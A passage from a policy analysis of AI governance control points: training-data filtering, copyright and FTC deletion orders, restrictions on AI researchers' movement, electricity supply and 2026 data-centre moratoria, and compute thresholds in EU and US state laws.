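Copyright law addresses the harm to authors and publishers. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the case affected how developers acquire books more than what their models learn from them. Licences can even add to a model's hazardous knowledge, because a developer that pays a scientific publisher for its archive gets papers it could not have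 copied from the open web.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template, they name the main datasets and the websites from which they took the most text. A newspaper can use the summary to find out whether a developer copied its articles. A biosecurity official could learn that a developer took text from a journal's website, but not which papers it used or whether it filtered out the dangerous ones.

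The most drastic measure is an order to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In 2022 it imposed a similar order on the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, over data that a diet app had collected from children. Such an order targets one offender precisely, but it removes all of the model's abilities, including those that did not come from the unlawful data. It also depends on the company having the only copies, so it would achieve little against a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

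### Abilities that have no subject of their own

Filters worked best when their target was narrow and easy to identify. Hazardous virology uses an unusual vocabulary and appears in a small share of documents, and viral proteins come with labels. Results are worse when the target is a behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two teams that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. Both teams found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad answers than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models, filtering gave no consistent protection against later training. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from knowing precise facts, but not from being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request, because neither requires precise knowledge.

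Models can also learn a skill from very few examples. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI trained in 2019, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. A filter that missed a similarly small share of its target might leave much of the skill in place.

Persuasion is extremely hard to filter out on its own because people try to persuade each other in advertisements, sermons, court speeches, novels and everyday arguments. A filter for openly manipulative text, such as manuals for fraudsters, would leave nearly all of this in the training data. Removing the rest would take out much of what people write to one another, and the model would probably lose its command of ordinary language too.

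With coding, filtering fails for a different reason. Source code is easy to recognise, so a developer could leave most of it out, but the model would then write poor code for everyone. A program that steals passwords uses the same loops, file operations and network requests as a program that backs up photographs. A narrower filter could remove collections of attack code, which might make a weak model less useful to criminals, but a strong model could probably work out many of the same techniques from its general knowledge of software.

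The same could eventually happen in biology. Rathi and Radford suggest that very capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a few that a user supplies. The largest model of known size in these published experiments has 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have. A model that size may never deduce a missing fact about a virus from textbook biology, but that is weak evidence about whether a much larger one could.

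## What do restrictions on researchers achieve?

Governments and employers can influence where researchers work, whether they travel and with whom they share their knowledge, but they cannot remove what researchers have already learned. The United States limits the help that Americans may give to Chinese chip plants, and China requires some AI specialists to get permission before going abroad. Visa rules, controls on sharing technology and employment contracts affect many more people.

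### Americans at Chinese chip plants

The American export controls of October 2022 covered people as well as chips and machines. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2022), "U.S. persons", who include citizens and permanent residents, need a licence to supply or service equipment that helps a plant in China develop or produce advanced chips. This applies even if American export law does not cover the equipment. Officials normally refuse the licence unless the plant's owner is headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. The rule's stated justification is that advanced chips can contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

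Gordon (2022), writing in Fortune, warned that the provision could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives. Evertiq, an electronics news site, estimated that 16 listed Chinese chip companies had 43 American executives. The provision applied only above technical limits, such as the 16 or 14 nanometre generation for processors, so plants making older chips could keep their American staff. An analysis published by WITA, a trade association in Washington, explained this to correct some early commentators, who had claimed that all Americans working on chips in China had to resign.

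Jeong's *US Export Controls Leave No Choice* reports that Yangtze Memory Technologies, whose products were near the limit for memory chips, asked Americans in core posts to resign that month. A senior engineer there said some of them had been key to the company's breakthroughs. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research also temporarily cut ties with the company, according to RSIS (2022), a Singaporean school of international studies.

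Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), which makes chipmaking tools in Shanghai, kept more of its Americans. Lilian Zhang's *Tech war* reports that two left its board within months. Two others gave up their status as core technical staff but remained employees, Shen reported in the South China Morning Post. Gerald Yin, the founder, renounced his US citizenship and took back his Chinese nationality, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). If the provision prompted his decision, it led him to give up his citizenship rather than leave AMEC.

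It is hard to say how much the departures slowed Chinese chipmaking, because the controls on equipment began in the same month. DIGITIMES reports that domestic tools made up 35 percent of the chipmaking equipment used in China in 2025. Chinese toolmakers also had record revenues that year, according to Tom's Hardware, though lithography remains their hardest problem. But the restrictions on foreign equipment gave Chinese plants a strong reason to buy domestic tools, so sales could have grown even if losing American staff did harm.

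Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* suggests that foreign subsidiaries of American toolmakers may have been trying to exploit a gap in the provision, until rules issued near the end of Biden's term covered their equipment directly.

### Permission to leave China

By May 2026, China had begun requiring some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for foreign travel, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by their importance to the country as well as by seniority or employer. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but didn't always need approval. In September, Bloomberg reported, as relayed by InternetUA, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission too, which gives executives who travel a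 reason to return if their relatives have to stay home.

Broader rules took effect in China on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the authorities may now bar citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

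Control over a few people can give a government power over a company based abroad. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore but kept engineers in Beijing and Wuhan, and Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. According to Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns*, Chinese officials reportedly barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country in March 2026 while they reviewed the sale. The state planning commission then ordered the companies to cancel the sale.

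Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). The founders have since taken back control, though China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes the company's ownership as unsettled. It is unclear whether the two men may now travel. Beijing could not undo whatever Meta's engineers had learned from Manus before it reversed the sale.

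Travel restrictions do little to keep people in China who aren't yet important enough to be on a list. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may respond by going abroad earlier in their careers. Those already abroad have a new reason to stay there. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that returns to China might now be "one way journeys".

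### Visas, shared technology and contracts

American visa rules range from narrow to very broad. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's efforts to turn civilian technology to military use. This resembles an export blacklist because it depends on a person's past affiliations, which can't show what the person will work on later.

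The H-1B visa allows American employers to hire foreign graduates for specialist jobs. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers outside the country, initially for a year. A leading AI company may pay a researcher several times that much and can afford the fee, but many universities and start-ups can't. The fee therefore selects researchers by their employer's budget, which has little to do with how dangerous their work is. Officials could make exceptions in the national interest, and foreign graduates already in the United States could generally switch to the visa without paying. As a result, the fee reduced the supply of researchers less than its size suggests.

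Export controls also apply to sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, American law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Published research is exempt. When the October 2022 rule extended the controls to more technology, it let foreign staff keep using what they already had access to and required a licence only for anything beyond that. This spared employers some disruption, and barring staff from technology they already knew would have achieved little anyway.

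Employers can restrict movement too, by barring staff from joining a competitor for a period after they leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce such clauses, but people who move still may not take trade secrets with them. A year's delay can matter in AI because methods become outdated quickly. However, these clauses protect the employer's secrets rather than the public, and they apply even when someone leaves for a more careful developer. Confidentiality clauses may also discourage staff from warning a regulator about a danger, which is one reason for whistleblower protection.

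### Who stays and who returns

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the United States loses the Chinese researchers it trains. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. With only 100 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 79 to 92 percent for the share who stayed.

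*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of people named on DeepSeek's papers. Zegart and Johnston updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Whole recorded career at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
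| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. This is compatible with the Carnegie result because Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and checked where they went, whereas Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers. Most of the latter group would probably be in China even if very few Chinese graduates of American universities returned.

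Carnegie's study is therefore the better guide to how many researchers stay, while the DeepSeek study is better evidence of how little the company depends on American training. More than half of DeepSeek's authors had no recorded affiliation outside China, so American visa rules could not have stopped their training.

The DeepSeek study took its career data from OpenAlex, an automated catalogue of academic papers. In 2025 OpenAlex placed some of the researchers at Boston Children's Hospital and a drug company, which suggests it had confused people with the same name. Such mistakes would tend to add foreign affiliations, so the share of researchers with purely Chinese careers may be higher than the table shows.

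In Carnegie's sample, the share of authors at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. The sample can't show how many researchers now choose not to come to the United States, but Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's best researchers are staying at home. The Hoover Institution warns that visa restrictions on Chinese students could speed this up by encouraging China to train more of its own.

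### The difficulty of choosing whom to restrict

If the United States had refused entry to all 100 researchers in Carnegie's sample to stop the ten who moved to China from taking their skills there, American institutions would have lost the 87 who stayed. Even if all ten moves were harmful, only 10 percent of those refused would have been the intended targets. Many of the 100 would probably have made their careers in China instead, so China could have ended up with far more than ten of them. The refusal would only have prevented them from learning what they did in America.

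Yang Zhilin's career is a stronger argument for restriction. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 returned to China to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight models in the world. If a few people like him matter more than hundreds of others, preventing one such departure could justify wrongly refusing many applicants who would have stayed. But he finished his first degree only in 2015, and a visa officer then could hardly have told him apart from those applicants.

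Important researchers are easier to identify later in their careers. Thirty-one people are listed as authors on all seven of DeepSeek's papers. Only ten of them have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, a smaller share than among all the papers' authors, so foreign experience may matter more at the top. China's travel restrictions can target such people because they have already proved themselves, whereas officials restricting entry have to guess who will become important.

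Even when officials pick the right person, they can't restrict only the harmful part of their work. An engineer who knows how to train a model on fewer chips can do it for a hospital or an army. The October 2022 provision deals with this by restricting work at certain plants, which officials can define in advance, but the restriction still applies regardless of how the chips made there are used.

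Knowledge also spreads without anyone emigrating. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and foreign developers can read them whether or not its researchers are allowed to travel. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* argues that China has other ways to benefit from its scientists abroad, so a famous researcher's return may harm the United States less than people think. By the same reasoning, some of a researcher's knowledge can reach China even if the researcher stays in America.

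Britain tried to keep its textile machinery and know-how at home during the first industrial revolution. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the restrictions failed to stop rivals in America and continental Europe from acquiring the technology. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and helped build similar machines in Rhode Island from memory. Modern AI research may spread faster, since much of it is online, but copying it also requires chips, which researchers who emigrate can't build from memory.

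### Recruitment and training

Governments can also use this control point to attract people. Recruitment can be very precise, because employers examine each person's work before making an offer. Hiring a researcher away from a rival strengthens one side and weakens the other without any prohibition. Simon (2026) credits American universities and companies with an exceptional "capture effect", meaning that they attract high-performing researchers from China and benefit from their work. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend research grants, more predictable visas and better preparation in American schools.

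Training specialists takes years and works only if graduates find jobs. *When Protectionism Kills Talent* (Canayaz, Erel and Gurun, 2024) found that American protectionist policies since 2018 reduced the chip industry's hiring of domestic talent, especially for junior posts, and that students with relevant skills increasingly moved to other industries. A government that subsidises training while its trade policy discourages hiring may therefore get few new specialists.

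Recruiting researchers makes sense as a way to stay ahead of a rival country, but it does much less to reduce the dangers from AI itself. A researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco may help build a more powerful model there, and criminals could misuse that model too.

### Discrimination and the security case

Restrictions based on nationality treat people as suspects because of where they come from. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. American prosecutors had brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, and many of those cases collapsed. Some researchers also said customs officers had searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew. Such treatment can drive people away even when no rule requires them to leave.

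Exit restrictions also raise a human rights objection. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises everyone's right to leave any country, including their own, but no general right to enter another. A refused visa can ruin a student's plans, but an exit ban can stop someone who has committed no offence from leaving the country. China has extended its restrictions to researchers' spouses and children, who may know nothing about AI.

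The security argument is that a government can't recall knowledge once it has left the country, so it has to act before it is sure. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a survey of leading figures in Chinese AI who had trained or worked at American institutions. One of them, the head of the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had done research at Facebook and Microsoft Research Asia. American employers have clearly helped train people who now lead Chinese institutions. But Microsoft Research Asia's main laboratory is in Beijing, so an American visa rule would not have kept him from working there.

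This argument best supports restrictions on particular work for particular employers, such as helping a military laboratory. Officials can investigate the employer and tell the researcher what is forbidden. The argument is much weaker for rules covering a whole nationality, because nearly nine in ten of the Chinese researchers in Carnegie's sample stayed and such rules may persuade others not to come.

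### When AI does some of the research

AI companies report that their own systems do a growing share of their research. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

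In a less encouraging outside test, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

If companies can automate engineering before other research work, restrictions on ordinary engineers will achieve less, because employers can replace some of the lost work with computing power. Economists are still trying to measure how much. Model weights would become more valuable to rivals, since a copied model would bring much of that engineering skill with it. People who can choose the research questions and recognise wrong answers would still be scarce, so China's approach of restricting selected individuals could become more effective than broad visa rules, provided officials can identify those people.

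## How far can electricity supply be used to govern AI?

Computing can replace some researchers' work only where there is enough electricity to run the chips. A large data centre needs consent from several bodies to get that electricity, and most of them had the power to refuse large customers long before chatbots existed. In 2026 American governors, regulators and city councils used these powers widely, though rarely because of what AI systems might do.

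### How a data centre gets its power

A developer that wants grid power applies to the local utility. The utility and the grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, then study whether the existing lines and power stations can handle the extra load. If they can't, someone has to build new lines or a substation first. The site also needs transformers to lower the voltage from the transmission lines to a level its equipment can use.

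Local authorities decide whether the developer may build, and environmental agencies control pollution. In Texas, for example, the state environmental agency issues permits for air pollution and stormwater runoff from construction sites, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

A developer can also generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, or build next to an existing power station. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains how this can shorten the wait for a grid connection in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the mid-Atlantic: a data centre that mostly powers itself can accept a grid supply that the operator may interrupt, so it may not have to wait for every network upgrade.

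The times below are rough and vary a lot between places.

| What the site needs | Who can refuse or delay it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator, utility regulator | One year to several, and longer if the grid needs new lines |
| Permission to build | City or county | Months to more than a year |
| Air and water permits | Environmental agency | Months to more than a year |
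| Large transformers | Manufacturers, by delivering late | Often two years or more |
| On-site gas turbines | Turbine makers, gas suppliers, environmental agency | Months for small mobile units, several years for large ones |

Missing a deadline can lengthen these times. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, now studies large requests in groups. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026) reports that the first group, called Batch Zero, was due to begin in summer 2026 and that ERCOT expects to accept applications for the next group in summer 2027.

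### How much power a training run needs

Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. We can estimate the power such a run needs by assuming that it lasts 90 days and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed. We also assume that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling.

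10²⁶ operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 90 days = about 32,000 chips

32,000 chips × 1.4 kW = about 45 MW

The run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours in total however long it takes, so a developer that can wait longer needs less power at any one time. The run would draw about 22 MW over 180 days, or about 135 MW over 30 days. Chips that do twice as much work per unit of electricity would halve all these figures.

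American grid rules mostly start at a slightly higher threshold. Texas's law on large electricity users applies above 75 MW. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, used 50 MW as its working definition of a large user in its June 2026 orders. The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that an earlier federal proposal would have started at 20 MW, and that each grid operator may still propose its own definition.

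| Training run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Rules for a new site of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU threshold) | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | None of those above |
| 10²⁶ operations (Biden's order) | 32,000 | 45 MW | Texas's 2026 audit, which starts at 25 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 450 MW | Texas's law, New York's pause and FERC's definition |

These rules count the power of a whole site, so they would cover a smaller run on a large campus, but the run would be hard to notice there. Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, had six of its eight buildings by September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of those six at 618 MW, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). The 45 MW run would use about 7 percent of that.

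If a developer split the run evenly among three sites, each would need only 15 MW, below every threshold in the table. Splitting makes training harder because the chips must exchange results over longer distances, but large companies already own several sites. Power rules are therefore a poor way to enforce a legal threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. They are more relevant to the largest runs, which can draw hundreds of megawatts.

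### Ireland and Singapore

Ireland restricted new connections because data centres were straining the grid around Dublin. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to favour applicants outside congested areas, and those that could generate their own power or reduce their demand when asked. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, then indicated that it was unlikely to connect more data centres in the Dublin area before 2028.

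Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, largely because sites that already had connection agreements kept expanding. Some developers planned to run on gas instead of grid electricity. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centres connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand.

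Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the electricity and land they used. It ended the pause in 2022 and the following year provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four operators, chosen partly for energy efficiency. Much of the demand went across the border to Johor, in Malaysia, where data-centre capacity grew from very little in 2021 to several hundred megawatts by 2025. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of this demand anyway. But Chinese companies now rent much of their overseas compute in Johor, so Singapore's pause probably contributed to a problem for American export controls.

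### The Texas law and the 2026 pause

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) is meant to separate serious projects from speculative ones. A customer that wants more than 75 MW at one site must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the land and make a financial commitment towards new transmission lines. It must also disclose any similar request in the state that might lead it to change or withdraw this one. According to the legislature's analysis, the bill's aims included making demand forecasts more credible and protecting households from outages by making large users share in power cuts.

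On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, and the state's utility commission to audit all data centres seeking connections before approving any more. Abbott (2026) wrote that ERCOT had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand, and that this could endanger the grid. About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centres. He also asked for information on their tax breaks, water use, ownership and effects on neighbours, but did not mention the behaviour of AI systems.

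The order delayed ERCOT's review of Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The research firm BNEF estimates that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (cited in Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Some of that demand might never have appeared. The chairman of the utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (quoted in Kern).

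In September Abbott extended the pause to state environmental permits. This mattered for data centres with their own generators, which may not need a grid connection but do need an air permit. Two campaign groups soon reported that the environmental agency had sent preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had not approved any permits.

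The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings. Its first data centre permit after that appears to have been for SpaceX's $24 billion Starbase project. By then, Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December.

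### Other moratoria of 2026

New York adopted the first statewide data-centre moratorium on 14 July, when an order from Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for new or expanded data centres able to use 50 MW or more. The order is meant to protect the environment and the power grid, according to the Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, though Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed end date. The order covers only projects whose state applications were still incomplete when it took effect. At that time, data centres requesting nearly 12 GW were waiting for a grid connection in the state, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026).

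New Mexico may follow. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) describes a proposed moratorium that could last 18 months. Supporters cite electricity prices and water use. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause large new projects on her first day in office.

Cities in California moved to restrict data centers after deciding that the state's new disclosure laws were too weak. Oakland approved a 45-day moratorium in October, and San Francisco adopted a similar one. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* cites a count by the campaign group Food & Water Watch of at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans passed or proposed in the state since June. Opponents mainly object to the strain on grids, water and air, but some also fear that AI will eliminate jobs. Blocking data centers in California would not necessarily prevent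 those job losses, because a model that replaces a Californian worker could just as easily run in Nevada.

By contrast, FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered six regional grid operators in June to justify their rules or change them so that data centres and other large users could connect faster, while protecting other customers from the cost. The orders don't apply to ERCOT, or to much of the Southeast and the West, where developers have proposed many data centres.

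### What a power rule can stop

A utility knows how much electricity a site uses but not what the site computes, so refusing to supply a new data centre affects every use of it. The 49.8 GW that the Texas audit might delay could power more than 1,100 simultaneous 45 MW training runs, but most of it would go to other work, including chatbots, business software and video.

New York's order is a little more selective. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, it exempts facilities primarily used for research, education, medical care or manufacturing, including Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for the state's universities. A power rule can therefore treat kinds of owner or building differently, but it can't separate dangerous experiments from harmless ones. New York's order would exempt a university laboratory even if it ran dangerous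 experiments.

These rules also act slowly. A moratorium on new sites leaves every existing data centre running, so it doesn't affect models that companies are training now. Over several years, it could limit how fast computing capacity grows if developers have nowhere else to build.

Cutting off an existing site would be much faster. The Texas law requires utilities to be able to reduce, when the grid is short of power, the load of most large users that connect after 2025. FERC also wants agreements with large users to record whether the operator can disconnect them remotely. But disconnection would interrupt every customer at the site, and many data centres have backup generators. In some emergencies the Texas law lets ERCOT tell customers to switch to those generators instead of shutting down, so a training run could continue.

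Power rules have a firmer legal basis than some of the newer controls on computing. Utilities and their regulators have long decided when and on what terms large customers may connect, whereas lawyers dispute whether American export law covers rented chips. But that authority is limited to particular purposes. The Texas law, for example, requires the utility commission to support business development while keeping the grid reliable and limiting the cost of lines that nobody ends up using. If a commission refused a connection because it feared the resulting AI model, it would have trouble justifying the decision on those grounds. Legislators could add AI safety to its duties, but the commission would then need expertise it doesn't have.

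Whether relocation counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the rule. If Ireland wants to relieve Dublin's grid, the rule works when a data centre goes to Norway instead. If a government wants to stop a company from building a dangerous model, the same move defeats the rule, because the company can use the finished model anywhere. On-site turbines may likewise spare the grid but allow the computing to go ahead. Kern reports that the projects now going ahead in Texas tend to have their own power, such as a Chevron gas plant that will supply Microsoft without a grid connection. On-site generation can add cost and local pollution, but a company racing to train a leading model may accept both to avoid waiting years for a grid connection.

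A government could attach conditions when it approves a new data centre. Singapore, for example, has selected operators for energy efficiency. A regulator could similarly require a new campus to check its customers' identities as a condition of connecting to the grid. This would apply only to new sites, but it would be more precise than refusing them electricity.

### Finding data centres from power and images

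Electricity records are more useful for finding large sites than for controlling them. A utility has to meter its customers, so it already knows where the largest loads are. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records, but it leaves other evidence, such as gas deliveries, air permits and heat.

xAI powered its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, partly with gas turbines before it had an air permit for them. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, and thermal images then showed that 33 were hot and therefore running. County officials later gave xAI a permit for 15.

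Satellite images also show construction, substations and the cooling equipment outside a building. Researchers can estimate a site's power capacity from the number and type of cooling units, since nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI combines such estimates with permits and company statements to track the largest campuses. Cooling-based estimates show how much power a site could use, which may be well above what it uses on a given day.

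Both methods work less well for smaller sites. The Texas audit covered 461 projects, and KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that 214 of them had requested between 25 and 75 MW. A new site for the 45 MW training run would be in that group, and officials would have no reason to single it out by size. Factories and cryptocurrency mines can also draw that much power.

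The Texas audit also indicates that officials can learn a lot when a grid connection depends on cooperation. Developers had previously ignored state surveys of their water use, but 95 percent responded once Abbott threatened to deny connections to projects that didn't comply. By 3 December, developers had indicated that they might agree to publication of their answers for only six projects, partly because they did not want to reveal exact locations.

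Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) lists the survey's nine sections, which include power, water, finances and ownership. None is about the computing itself. The ownership answers could still help officials who enforce the export rules on rented chips, because those rules depend partly on who controls a company. To find out who rents the machines and whether the renters are training a large model, officials would have to ask the data centre's operator or its customers.

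## What can be checked or stopped at the developer before release?

A company training a model can tell what the data centre is computing, unlike the utility that powers it. Very few companies train the most advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. These companies can test what a model is able to do, which nobody can learn by inspecting chips or power supply, and they can change or abandon the model before release. At that stage, however, they don't know who will use it or for what.

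### Which developers the laws cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can apply the same label to models below the threshold. Williams and colleagues list model evaluations and adequate cybersecurity among the duties of developers whose models are classified this way.

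California's SB 53 covers companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company is covered from the day it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. Covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet objections to the bill.

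Other states have copied California's revenue test. New York originally used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it switched to California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois uses the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois also requires large developers to have yearly independent audits, a requirement California dropped.

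| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for heavier duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | January 2027 |

In the three states, the heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both tests. The revenue test exempts small firms, but it could also exempt a well-funded company that sells nothing. The start-up Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without offering a product.

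### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends using compute as a filter to identify the models most likely to have dangerous abilities, so that regulators can examine them more closely. This filter worked reasonably well while developers improved models mostly by making them larger and training them on more text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why it now works less well.

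One reason is that some kinds of training add far more ability per operation than others. OpenAI gave o1 additional training in working through a problem before answering. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on the earlier GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's main run. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, which doesn't count as training.

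Official totals may also leave out a lot of the compute developers use. With distillation, the rules often count only the smaller model's training. About a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4 went into generating synthetic text. The EU counts this kind of compute, but Biden's 2023 order did not. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if regulators ignore abandoned branches and repeated work, developers can keep much of the process out of the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder cases, such as whether to count work lost when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release.

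A developer can make a finished model more capable without extra training by giving it tools such as a web browser or a coding environment.

Two open-weight models show how badly the EU's threshold can sort models. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which is almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek released R1 six months later. It had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights active for each, and the usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token:

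6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning for a sister model, R1-Zero, added about a fifth to the training compute. A similar amount for R1 would bring its total to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported a GPQA Diamond score of 71.5 percent for R1, against 51.1 percent for Llama, which is above the threshold. Science questions are a poor measure of danger, but the case for a compute threshold depends on compute tracking ability, and here it didn't. Both models fall below California's higher threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think that OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding, probably does too.

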